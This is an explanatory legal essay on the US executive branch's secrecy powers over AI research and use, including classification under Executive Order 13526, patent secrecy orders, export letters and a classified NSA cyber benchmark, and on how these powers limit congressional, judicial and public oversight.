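# US government secrecy powers over AI research and what they would do to oversight

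## What can the US government keep secret about AI, and who normally checks it?

The executive branch of the United States government has several legal powers to keep work on artificial intelligence (AI) secret, nearly all of them older than modern AI. Congress created some by statute, presidents created others by order, and one comes from the courts. The most familiar power is classification, in which an official marks information as needing protection for national security, and only people with a security clearance and a need to know may then see it. Other powers cover patent applications, nuclear information, exports and evidence in lawsuits.

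Governments keep such secrets so that rivals and criminals cannot copy a dangerous method or prepare against it. Secrecy also limits, to varying degrees, what the people who check the government can see. A congressional committee may review a classified program every year while newspapers know nothing about it, and another program may be unknown to both. Secrecy about AI could therefore either remove oversight of the government's use of it or leave that oversight to fewer people.

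### Secret research and secret use

Secrecy can cover AI research, including training methods, test results and model weights (the numbers learned in training that make up a model and let anyone with enough computing power run it). It can also cover the government's use of AI for purposes such as surveillance, choosing military targets or ordinary administration, like deciding who gets a visa. The reasons for secrecy and the harm it can do differ between the two.

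*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how the government might restrict dangerous AI, suggests that some AI research could become as sensitive as the research behind weapons of mass destruction, and that classifying it could keep it from rogue actors. It cites a precedent from physics. Around 1940, a group of scientists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, withheld several papers, including one whose measurements indicated that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. The withheld paper might have corrected their error. Mark and Scher acknowledge that the example is limited because the basic science behind the bomb had been in open journals for decades. The same is true of much of the basic science behind today's AI.

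Secrecy about how an agency uses AI needs a different justification. If an agency reveals which messages its software flags, its targets can learn to write messages that escape it. But mistakes and abuses reach people when the software is used, and oversight is meant to find those mistakes and abuses.

President Donald Trump issued two documents on AI in the first week of June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409, mostly concerns security and directs agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) concerns the government's own use of AI in defense and intelligence. It directs agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly, forbids them to use AI for censorship or unlawful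 surveillance, and provides for a classified annex on sensitive matters.

Test results can be both research findings and clues to what an agency can do. Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, finds that a new model can break into a common type of industrial control system. This is a finding about the model, but also a strong hint about what the NSA could now do with it and what everyone else has to defend against. An overseer checking whether an agency uses AI lawfully can usually manage without the model's weights or training recipe. Managing without test results is much harder, because they show how often the system errs and what it can do. This is one reason Tech Policy Press, in a critique of the June order's accountability gaps, singled out the decision to classify the benchmark.

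### Government information and private information

Whether information can be classified also depends on whose it is. The rules come from *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Barack Obama signed and which is still in force. Among other conditions, an official may classify information only if the US government owns it, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it. A targeting system that the Air Force pays a contractor to build meets this condition, but a training method that an engineer thinks of at a start-up with no government ties does not.

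Private companies do most of the work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, so officials can currently classify only a small part of it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call this arrangement, in which the government intervenes little, "Light-Touch." They contrast it with a US National Project, in which the government itself would race to build advanced AI. (They regard both as dangerous and favor building the capacity for an international halt.) In a national project, nearly all frontier research would be government information, and officials could classify it under the existing rules if it met the other conditions.

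AI companies keep their model weights and many of their methods as trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors do not have it, and the law protects it as long as the owner takes care to keep it confidential. No official has to justify this secrecy, and it has no set end date. Even when companies have given the government access to their models, the public has learned little. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements that gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing, and they did not cover some frontier companies.

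Companies already keep much of their frontier research from the public. Government secrecy would add to this and change who decides what to disclose. A company can now publish its own trade secret if it thinks the public needs a warning, or show it to an outside tester under a confidentiality agreement. Once a government secrecy rule covers the same information, the company needs permission to do either.

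Mark and Scher think the government cannot impose such a rule on private AI research under current law. In their reading, no existing agency power extends that far, and courts would require Congress to have clearly authorized a rule with such large economic and political effects. Even with a new statute, the government would have to defend a prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional.

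The two kinds of secrecy often apply to the same system. An intelligence agency might license a commercial model to sort intercepted messages. The model's weights would remain the company's trade secret, while the list of people whose messages go into the system would be classified. An investigator would have to overcome the company's trade secret claims to learn how the model works, and the agency's classification to learn how the agency uses it.

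### The powers side by side

Classification is the broadest of these powers. The president, the vice president, agency heads and officials to whom they delegate the power can classify information, which is ordinarily open until one of them does so.

A secrecy order works through the patent system. *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, a section of the U.S. Code that codifies part of the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, requires the Commissioner of Patents to withhold a patent and order the invention kept secret when a defense agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) counted 5,792 such orders in effect that year, and 43 of the new ones applied to inventors who were neither government employees nor contractors.

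Restricted Data is the category of nuclear information that is secret under the Atomic Energy Act, whoever produces it. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, it covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it is created, without any official decision. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, point out that the rule covers even a student who works out a bomb design alone, and they argue that it could cover an AI model that produces one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, goes further and cites this nuclear category as precedent for restricting research on AI algorithms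 and chips. Under current law, no AI research is born secret merely because it is about AI.

An "is informed" letter is a private letter from the Commerce Department telling one company that it now needs an export licence for a given item or activity. In June 2026 the department sent one to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before sharing two of its models with any foreign national anywhere, according to Cyber Security News in *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. The department withdrew the requirement 18 days later, the same outlet reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

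Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the NSA use a classified benchmark to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model", one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Developers may decline to hand over a model for early review, but Breaking Defense (2026) noted that they cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment and may never learn the result.

Finally, the state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence from a civil lawsuit when disclosure would endanger national security. Withholding the evidence can end the case. *The State Secrets Privilege* (Elsea and Liu, 2022) traces this power to Supreme Court decisions of 1876 and 1953.

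| Power | Legal source | Who can use it | Whom it binds | Must a court or Congress act first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Executive Order 13526 | President, vice president, agency heads and their delegates | Officials, contractors and others who hold government information under a duty to protect it | No |
| Secrecy order | Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 (35 U.S.C. 181) | Commissioner of Patents, once a defense or other interested agency asks | The patent applicant | No; the applicant can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce |
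| Restricted Data | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | Applies automatically; the Attorney General can seek to enforce it | Anyone, including independent discoverers | Not for nuclear information, though only a court can grant an injunction; Congress would have to legislate to cover AI research in general |
| "Is informed" letter | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the export regulations | Commerce Department | The company that receives it | No |
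| Classified benchmark | Executive Order 14409 | Director of the NSA, after consulting other officials | Federal agencies; developers choose whether to give early access | No |
| State secrets privilege | Supreme Court decisions, chiefly *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) | Head of the department that controls the information | Parties to a civil lawsuit | A judge must accept the claim; Congress need not act |

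These powers hide information in different senses. The export letter restricted who could use two models but did not forbid Anthropic to talk about them publicly. It is in the table because an agency can send such a letter privately to one company without first publishing a rule.

The last column describes what the law requires before the government acts, and a court may still strike down the action later. That timing mattered with the letter to Anthropic, because foreign users lost access before the legal question was settled. Nine months before the letter, Mark and Scher had written that no agency had authority to place upstream restrictions on frontier AI, but the Commerce Department found a basis in export law. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, described the worldwide requirement as unprecedented, and a customer with employees in Canada sued to have it set aside.

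### Who normally checks

Congressional committees, inspectors general, courts, the press and the public all oversee the executive branch, but secrecy limits some of them far more than others. Members of Congress and inspectors general can often see classified material if the executive gives them what they ask for, while reporters, voters and most people who sue the government cannot.

To oversee an AI program, a congressional committee needs to know that it exists, what it costs, what rules govern it and whether the agency follows them. The committee learns this from agency reports and witnesses, and from the companies that do the work, which it can subpoena. The companies are especially important sources on AI because they often understand the systems better than the agencies that buy them. On November 20, 2026, Trump ordered all federal contractors to notify the White House of congressional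 requests about their work with the executive branch. *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress* (Higham, 2026) reports that contractors must also withhold communications that the White House or an agency considers protected by executive privilege, the doctrine that lets presidents keep some internal communications confidential. A company that refuses could lose its contracts. Days earlier, the White House counsel had told agencies to get approval before their employees agree to testify. Neither step mentions AI, but both can keep unclassified facts about an AI system from a committee because neither depends on classification. Lawmakers can contest a privilege claim in court, but that takes time.

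Inspectors general are watchdog officials inside federal agencies. To audit an AI system, they need its test results, a record of what it recommended and a record of what staff then did. Without the record of staff actions, an inspector cannot tell whether staff reviewed the system's output or merely approved it. NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use, and it called for a governance policy with reporting requirements within 90 days. It also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, and an agency that grants an exception must report it to two of the president's advisers. The published text gives inspectors general and Congress no role in any of this and no new access to information, though they keep their powers under other laws.

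Courts can act only when somebody brings a case. A plaintiff has to know enough to say what the government did and show that it caused harm, but a traveler whom a program wrongly flags may never learn that the program exists. If a case reaches court and the government claims the state secrets privilege, the judge has to decide whether disclosing the evidence poses a reasonable danger to national security. Elsea and Liu explain that a judge may decide this without reading the evidence, particularly when the plaintiff's need for it is weak.

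The press and the public need the least technical detail. They need to know what sorts of decisions the government gives to AI, under what rules, and how often those decisions go wrong. Their main legal tool is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency withholds them. The act exempts properly classified records, and FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1* explains that a presidential executive order sets the test for proper classification. The executive branch therefore writes much of the standard that limits what requesters can get from it. Under the current order, an agency may classify a record after someone has requested it if a senior official takes part and considers each document separately.

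People can still use FOIA to learn how many secrets of a given kind the government is keeping, even when they can't learn the contents. The Federation of American Scientists used it to learn that 5,680 patent secrecy orders were in effect at the end of fiscal year 2016, including 121 new ones. The figures don't indicate what the inventions were.

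## Which AI work can the executive classify without asking Congress?

The executive can classify AI work that agencies do themselves or pay contractors to do, but not research a company does on its own. Congress has no part in individual decisions, and presidents wrote the rules in executive orders.

Congress has never explicitly authorized classification by executive order, but according to *Security Classification of Information*, it has approved the practice implicitly, for instance by exempting properly classified records from FOIA. The Supreme Court gave the practice a stronger legal basis in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The majority wrote that the president's power to classify information and control access to it comes mainly from his constitutional role as commander in chief and exists apart from any grant by Congress. Congress can still legislate on classification, because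 an executive order cannot override a statute. It has mostly left classification to the president, and the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) says the executive branch decides, for the most part, what information is classified.

Executive Order 13526 still governs classification almost 17 years after President Obama issued it. In 2022 the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, began working on an overhaul of the system. They had produced no new policy by the end of 2024, according to the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) from the Information Security Oversight Office, the National Archives office that oversees classification across the government. The Congressional Research Service (2025) cited the order as current guidance that December,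 and its implementing regulations were still in effect in August 2026. A president can replace the order at any time, as Ronald Reagan did with Jimmy Carter's in 1982 and Obama did with Bill Clinton's in 2009.

### The four conditions

An official may classify information under Executive Order 13526 only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The official has written authority to make original classification decisions, meaning the first decision that a piece of information needs protection.
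2. The US government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
3. The information belongs to at least one of eight categories.
4. The official determines that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The first condition is easy to meet. Nineteen agencies told the Information Security Oversight Office that 1,661 of their officials held this authority in fiscal year 2024.

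The third condition excludes little AI work that an official would want to classify. One category covers "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", and a training method could fit there. A model's ability to break into computers could fit the category that covers the capabilities and vulnerabilities of systems. Software that sorts intercepted messages would count as an intelligence method.

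Information is classified as Confidential if its disclosure is expected to cause damage, Secret if the expected damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave. An official with significant doubt about the need to classify information is supposed to leave it unclassified. The official must also set a date for the classification to end, which is ten years away by default and usually no more than 25. Under the default, a test result classified in 2026 could stay secret until 2036, when the model it describes will probably be long out of use.

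The order also forbids officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to spare a person or agency embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. These bans depend on the official's purpose, which is hard to prove. Suppose a test report shows that a targeting model often mistakes farm vehicles for rocket launchers. The report would embarrass the agency that bought the model, but an enemy could also use it to learn how to confuse the model. An official could classify the report to avoid the embarrassment and cite the risk of helping an enemy as the reason.

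A separate rule bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. It would probably cover a theorem about why neural networks learn at all, but probably not research on making models better at finding software flaws. In its June 2026 order on AI, the White House declared that advanced AI capabilities raise new national security considerations. Officials could readily cite that declaration to argue that much frontier research is clearly related to national security.

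### Why private research stays outside

Because the categories are so broad, the second condition is the main barrier to classifying private AI research. The order's definition of "information" includes the same condition.

The government's power over companies that depend on its contracts and permits does not by itself give it "control" of their information under the order. eCFR's *Reporting and Definitions*, part of the federal regulations that implement the order, defines control as the authority of the agency that originates information to regulate access to it. On this reading, an agency does not control a training method that a company devised for itself, because no agency originated it. Nor does an agency that receives a company's model weights for testing control them merely because it holds a copy, although it does own the report it writes about them.

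Carter's order, the White House's *Executive Order 12065* (1978), stated the limit more directly. It barred officials from classifying the product of non-government research unless the product drew on classified information the developer had received or the government had acquired a proprietary interest in it. Its replacement, the White House's *Classifications of National Security Information* (1982), kept the ban on classifying basic research. Obama's order also has that ban but no counterpart to Carter's clause, so whether officials can classify private research now depends on the ownership condition.

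A president could delete that condition too, but this would have limited effect on researchers outside government. Executive orders mostly govern how agencies run themselves. *Security Classification of Information* explains that someone who disobeys one risks a reprimand or the loss of a job. A researcher with no government job, contract or clearance faces no such penalty. Restricted Data can include privately owned information, as Quist points out in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, but Congress had to pass a statute for that.

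### How a company's work comes inside

A company usually comes under these rules by agreeing to them. When an agency hires a company to build a model, the company is producing information for the government, which meets the second condition. Such work is likely to increase, because Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in defense and intelligence calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

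If the work involves existing secrets, the company first needs its own clearance under the National Industrial Security Program, the government's system for protecting classified information in private hands. Each employee on the project then needs a personal security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know the information. The executive branch decides who has a need to know, so a company cannot assign a safety researcher to examine a classified system on its own authority.

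The regulations count contractors and their subcontractors as "employees" for classification purposes. If a contractor's engineer produces something she believes should be classified, she must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. This duty does not extend to the company's unrelated private research, because the order defines "information" narrowly.

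Most classification is derivative, which means it applies a decision that has already been made. Cleared people carry existing markings into new documents or follow a classification guide, which lists the classified facts about a subject and the level of each. If a guide lists a model's error rate on some task as Secret, everyone who writes that rate down has to mark the document Secret. In fiscal year 2017, the last year with government-wide data, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one, according to Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026).

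Officials can also classify a collection of unclassified facts if the facts together reveal something that they don't reveal separately. For example, a list of every commercial AI tool that an intelligence agency has bought could show what the agency is working on, even if the record of any single purchase is harmless.

A special access program restricts classified information further. The attorney general, the director of national intelligence, the secretaries of State, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, and their top deputies can each create one, and the president can authorize others to do so. Unless a statute requires the program, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules for its classification level would not protect it. The number of people with access should be "reasonably small", and the agency head must review the program every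 year. The Information Security Oversight Office is entitled to access, but for extraordinarily sensitive programs an agency can limit that access to the office's director. None of these officials needs Congress's approval to start a program, though separate laws require reports to Congress.

Compartmentalizing secret work can make it less safe. According to Quist's history of the Manhattan Project, the project's strict division of knowledge delayed the work at least once and allegedly nearly caused an accidental nuclear chain reaction at a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In an AI company, a special access program could similarly separate the few engineers who know how an agency uses a model from the colleagues who know how that model tends to fail.

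### What people accept in exchange for access

People who sign the government's standard nondisclosure agreement promise never to reveal classified information without authorization, even after they leave the job. Those with access to the most sensitive intelligence usually also agree to prepublication review, which requires them to submit later writing on related subjects to the government before they show it to a publisher.

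The Supreme Court enforced such a promise in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. For purposes of the case, the government conceded that the book contained no classified information. The Court still held that Snepp had breached a duty of trust and awarded the government his profits. Three justices dissented. In 2021 a federal appeals court upheld the current review system against a challenge by five former officials, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case.

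An AI engineer who accepts this kind of access for a six-month project may therefore have to submit her articles about military AI for government review for the rest of her career, even those that contain no secrets. A colleague who never accepted access can publish the same argument without review. Companies that do classified work will gradually employ more people in her position, who are also the people who know most about how the government uses AI.

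The executive also exerts control by refusing or revoking clearances, and courts rarely interfere. Thomas Egan, whose case produced the passage on presidential power, was a laborer at a submarine base. The Navy denied him a clearance, citing his criminal record and past drinking problems, then dismissed him because the job required one. The Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of the denial. The Court described a clearance as a prediction about a person's future conduct and said outsiders are badly placed to second-guess it. Congress can still provide for more review, and courts have heard some constitutional claims, but an engineer who argues only that an agency misjudged her has little chance in court.

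### Federally funded research

Federally funded university research falls between government and private work. An agency could argue that a laboratory produces its results for the government, at least under some contracts. National Security Decision Directive 189, which Reagan issued in 1985, limits how agencies can use that argument. It covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely.

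Under the directive, the results should remain unrestricted as far as possible. An agency that wants to control them must classify them, and it should decide whether classification is appropriate before awarding the grant or contract. If the research is unclassified, the agency may not restrict how scientists conduct or report it unless a statute provides otherwise. A professor who takes an unclassified federal grant to study how language models represent facts can therefore expect to publish what she finds.

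The directive protects AI research less than it protected physics and engineering research in the 1980s. It excludes companies' proprietary research and industrial development, which now make up most frontier AI work. It is also only presidential policy. Reagan issued it and the George W. Bush administration reaffirmed it in 2001, but a president could withdraw it without Congress.

### One company, four pieces of work

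A hypothetical AI company sells public access to a model and is building a version for an intelligence agency. The NSA has scored the public model on a classified test of cyber skills. An employee without a clearance has written a paper on her own time, without government money. The first condition doesn't distinguish between these items, because the government could find an official with the right authority for any of them.

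| Item | Is it government information? | Category and likely damage | Can an official classify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | No, the company built it for itself | Capabilities of systems; adversaries could misuse it | No |
| Intelligence agency's version | Yes, the company is producing it for the agency | Intelligence methods; targets could learn to evade it | Yes |
| Score on the classified test | Yes, the NSA produced it | Capabilities of systems; it could tell attackers which model to use | Yes |
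| Employee's paper | No | Depends on its contents | No |

The executive can't classify the public model without asking Congress, even if it is the most dangerous of the four items, because danger matters only for the last two conditions. Licensing the model to the agency doesn't change this, since the company still owns it. If the government bought the model outright, the executive could classify it.

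Suppose engineers continue training the agency's version of the model on intercepted messages. The 2009 order treats generating classified information "in new form" as derivative classification, and a model that can repeat the messages plainly contains them. An agency would therefore have good reason to classify the new weights at the same level as the messages. The original weights would remain the company's. The status of a general training technique that an engineer learns on the project and wants to use in the public model is less clear. If the technique would reveal something classified, she can't use it there, and she may have to ask the agency whether it would.

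The score belongs to the NSA, no matter who built the model. If the NSA shares it with the company's cleared staff, their agreements forbid them to publish it. The results of the company's own tests still belong to the company, even if they expose the same weakness, unless someone used knowledge from the classified test to design them.

No official can classify the employee's paper, however alarming it is. The agency could ask her not to publish it, and her employer could treat the contents as a trade secret. If she had worked on the agency's version, though, she might have to let the government review the paper before she published it.

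### Overclassification and the weak bans

The officials who oversee the classification system think the government classifies too much. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office told the president in 2025 that overclassification was one of several longstanding problems that erode public trust and put national security at risk. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) calls the problem chronic and warns that it slows the sharing of intelligence. The board, which Congress created as an advisory body, wants the government to release 17 of the 9/11 Commission's interview transcripts and a summary of the intelligence reports that presidents received before the attacks. The records were still classified more than two decades after the attacks, against the commission's wishes.

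Nobody knows how much information officials classify wrongly. Inspectors from the oversight office reviewed 161 classified documents at five agencies in fiscal year 2024 and found errors in 34% of them. The most common error was a missing list of sources, so the figure is a poor measure of how often the contents didn't deserve protection. The inspectors also reviewed nine classification guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds military research. Those findings are more worrying because each guide can govern thousands of documents. Eight guides were deficient, and three either gave no specific reasons for classifying or left too much to the reader's judgment. At one agency, the training for people who apply markings omitted some of the required material on the bans.

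Penalties for breaking the bans are mild. An official who classifies something improperly, even on purpose, risks a reprimand, suspension, dismissal or loss of access, and the official's own agency decides which. Disclosing classified information, by contrast, can lead to criminal charges under laws summarized in the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023). A cautious official therefore has good reason to classify when in doubt, even though doubtful information should stay unclassified under the order.

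Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010, as the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* notes, but left the classification standards to the president. Harper wants Congress to write the standards into law, as a bipartisan commission recommended in the 1990s. She also proposes fining the senior leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify and rewarding employees who successfully challenge a classification.

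Outsiders cannot enforce the bans directly because the order gives them no rights in court, though a judge in a FOIA case can consider whether an agency classified a record properly. The order encourages people with authorized access to challenge classifications internally and forbids retaliation against them. They can appeal to a panel of officials from six parts of the executive branch, and an agency that loses there can appeal to the president. A contractor's cleared engineers are the people most likely to notice that an agency is hiding an embarrassing failure of a classified AI system. But their employer depends on the agency for the contract, and they need security clearances, which *Egan* makes hard to regain.

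## Can a patent secrecy order silence an AI inventor?

A secrecy order can silence an AI inventor, but only one who has applied for a patent. Unlike the classification rules, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers inventions that the government neither owns nor controls. Once a private inventor files an application, a defense agency can have a secrecy order placed on the invention, and the inventor can then go to prison for describing it to outsiders.

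The Act exists because patents require publication. An inventor gets a temporary monopoly and in return describes the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to make and use it, but a foreign army can read that description too. The United States issued its first secrecy orders in the First World War and revived them in the Second. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor 2026) explains that by 1951 a peace treaty with Japan was about to end the wartime orders and make those inventions public, so Congress made the power permanent.

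### From application to order

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screens every application on arrival, including provisional applications, cheap placeholders that inventors file to secure an early date. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) reports figures from a lawsuit by the examiners' union. Of nearly 9,000 examiners, 25 screen about 600,000 applications a year as a side duty, spending little more than two minutes on each. In that time, a screener can check whether a subject resembles something on a list, but can hardly judge what a new training method would let an adversary do.

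The legal test for a secrecy order depends on who owns the invention. If the government has a property interest in it, the head of the interested agency only has to believe that publication "might" harm national security. For a private invention, the Commissioner of Patents opens the application to the defense agencies after finding that publication might be harmful. If one of them then concludes that publication "would" be harmful, the Commissioner must issue the order. The U.S. Code does not provide for a hearing beforehand, and no judge has to approve.

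The defense agencies include the Defense Department, the Energy Department and any other agency the president designates. USPTO's *The Secrecy Order Program in the United States Patent & Trademark Office* (1991) also lists the NSA among those that recommend orders. During a review, the USPTO holds back publication for at least six months from filing or three months from the referral, whichever ends later. This makes no difference to most applicants, because the office normally publishes applications only after 18 months.

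An order lasts for up to a year. The agency can renew it for another year as often as it determines that the national interest still requires secrecy. An order in force during a war lasts until a year after the fighting ends, and one in force during a national emergency declared by the president lasts until six months after the emergency ends.

### What an order forbids

A secrecy order covers the invention itself as well as the application. According to USPTO's *Secrecy Orders* (2022), a chapter of the manual that examiners follow, it restricts disclosure "in any form", which would include a conference paper or a blog post. How much the owner may still do depends on the kind of order:

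- An export-control order (Type I) covers unclassified technology with military or space uses. The owner can still make and sell the invention in the United States and share it for legitimate business purposes, subject to export law.
- A classified-information order (Type II) goes to owners who have a security agreement with the Defense Department. They must protect the invention as they would any other classified material.
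- A general order (Type III) forbids the owner to tell anyone new without the Commissioner's written consent, although the USPTO often attaches a permit that loosens this.

According to the USPTO's 1991 description, general orders cover information that is sensitive enough to classify but that officials cannot classify because the government has no known property interest in it. Private AI research fits this description, so a general order can do much of what classification would do, but only if someone has filed a patent application.

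The disclosure rules would be awkward for an AI company. After the order arrives, the invention's owner may not reveal it to anyone who did not already know of it, including employees. If the owner had already told a US citizen in the country about the invention, the owner must warn that person about the order. If the owner had told a foreign national, the owner must report that disclosure to the USPTO and not mention the order to that person. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals, so a company might have to hide from one of its own engineers that a method she uses every day is under an order.

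Anyone who knows of an order and willfully discloses the invention risks up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*. The USPTO can also declare the invention abandoned, and the applicant then forfeits all claims against the government based on it.

The same chapter of the code restricts patent applications abroad. An inventor needs a licence to file in another country for an invention made in the United States during the first six months after filing at home. The US filing counts as a request for that licence. Someone who files abroad without one can lose the right to a US patent, and willful violators face the same criminal penalties as for breaking a secrecy order. The USPTO can grant a licence retroactively for honest mistakes, and it expects about 144 requests for retroactive licences a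 year, according to USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025).

### Petitions, appeals and compensation

The owner of an invention can petition the USPTO to rescind a secrecy order, for instance because the invention has already appeared in print. The USPTO forwards the petition to the defense agency for a decision, according to its *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026). If the agency refuses, the owner has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The owner can also offer to cut the sensitive passages, if the application still explains the invention without them.

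Few owners try to get a secrecy order lifted or loosened. The USPTO expects about five petitions for rescission a year and 20 for permission to disclose or for a modification, while more than 6,000 orders are in force. Most orders cover inventions the government paid for, whose owners have little reason to object. Private inventors have more reason, but they may not know why an agency picked out their application, as Nestor points out, which would make the agency's reason hard to rebut.

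Cleared examiners continue to assess the application in a secure location. If they find that the invention deserves a patent, the USPTO notifies the owner, who may then ask the agency that requested the order for compensation. If the two sides cannot agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the owner can sue for the rest. A House committee concluded in 1980 that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real". The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* reports that the inventors Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic sued the Air Force in May 2014 and settled for $63,000 in December 2015. An AI company would have to prove what it could have earned from a method it could never license, in a field where methods go out of date quickly.

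### How many orders there are

A "John Doe" order is a secrecy order on a private inventor whose work the government neither supported nor owns. About half of the 85 new secrecy orders in fiscal year 2018 were John Doe orders. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reproduces the USPTO's counts for the next few years.

| Fiscal year | In effect at year's end | New | Rescinded | New general orders requested by the Defense Department | New John Doe orders |
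|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 4 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 21 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 26 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 102 | 0 |

*Your patent sucks* (2026), by the patent attorney Steve Hansen, reports 6,543 secrecy orders in effect and 18 new John Doe orders for fiscal year 2025.

The total grows because agencies renew most orders and rescind few. New orders nearly tripled to 356 in 2024, and the Navy and the Air Force requested 281 of them. The union's court filing put the number of new orders at about 50 a year, which fits 2020 and 2021 but is far too low for 2024. The NSA, probably the agency most interested in AI that can break into computers, requested only two orders in the five years.

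Not every John Doe order silences its recipient. In 2020, all but 11 of the 45 new orders were export-control orders, so at least 10 of the 21 John Doe orders were of that milder kind. The count of zero John Doe orders for 2024 is harder to interpret. Agencies requested 102 general orders that year, and the USPTO said in 1991 that general orders were only for inventions in which the government has no known interest. If that is still true, some of those 102 should have been counted as John Doe orders. The published figures don't explain why none were.

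### Is any AI invention under an order?

No secrecy order on an AI invention is publicly known. This is weak evidence that none exists, since recipients are barred from describing their inventions and the USPTO publishes the number of orders but not their subjects. Inventions are hard to trace even after their orders end. Agencies rescinded 77 orders in fiscal year 2018, and when the Federation of American Scientists asked whether any of those inventions had since received a patent, the USPTO had no record of any such patent.

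The lists that screeners work from would answer part of the question, but the current one is classified. The government released a 2009 edition with almost everything blacked out, so the most recent readable edition dates from 1971. Nestor cites its entries on chemical warfare agents, solar generators, inflatable boats and noise devices for psychological warfare. None of these entries concerns computing, but the list also has a catch-all entry for weapons systems whose components produce "a unique result or results", and software could be such a component.

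In 1991 screeners also consulted export-control lists, which have long covered computers and encryption. Secrecy orders have been placed on ways of processing information before. In 1978 the NSA had orders placed on a cipher device by the computer scientist George Davida and on a voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai and his partners. A method for training a model to find software flaws or steer drones would resemble these inventions closely enough to catch a screener's attention, but one that only makes training cheaper probably would not, even if it mattered more in the long run.

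In 2012 the USPTO asked for public comments on whether the government should also keep patents secret to protect economic security, a change that could have subjected such general methods to secrecy orders. The office took no position. The Federation of American Scientists' *Patent Office Weighs Patent Secrecy for “Economic Security”* objected that the idea could conceivably cover every new invention. The statute still permits secrecy orders only on national security grounds.

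### Two companies with the same training method

Suppose two AI companies independently discover a training method that makes models much better at finding flaws in software. Neither has government funding or a security agreement.

The first company files a provisional application in January. A screener refers it to the NSA, which concludes that publication would harm national security, and in April the Commissioner issues a general order with no permit attached. The forty engineers who already know the method can keep using it, because the order restricts only disclosure. The company can also keep selling access to the model, since customers who send it questions don't learn how the company trained it. But the company has to cancel its planned paper, and it can't explain the method to a new engineer without permission. Read literally, the ban also covers disclosure to an outside safety tester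 or a congressional aide.

The second company keeps the method as a trade secret. Nobody screens the method, and the NSA may never hear of it. The company can brief a safety tester or publish a warning that the method makes models more dangerous. It runs the ordinary risks of a trade secret, such as a departing employee taking the method to a competitor, and it has no patent to stop a rival that discovers the method independently. Many AI companies would accept those risks because a patent on a training method is hard to enforce. A company can rarely tell how a rival trained its model.

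The order therefore hides how the first company built its model, but the model stays on sale. It does nothing about the second company, which has the same dangerous knowledge.

### Does the Act reach only people who seek a patent?

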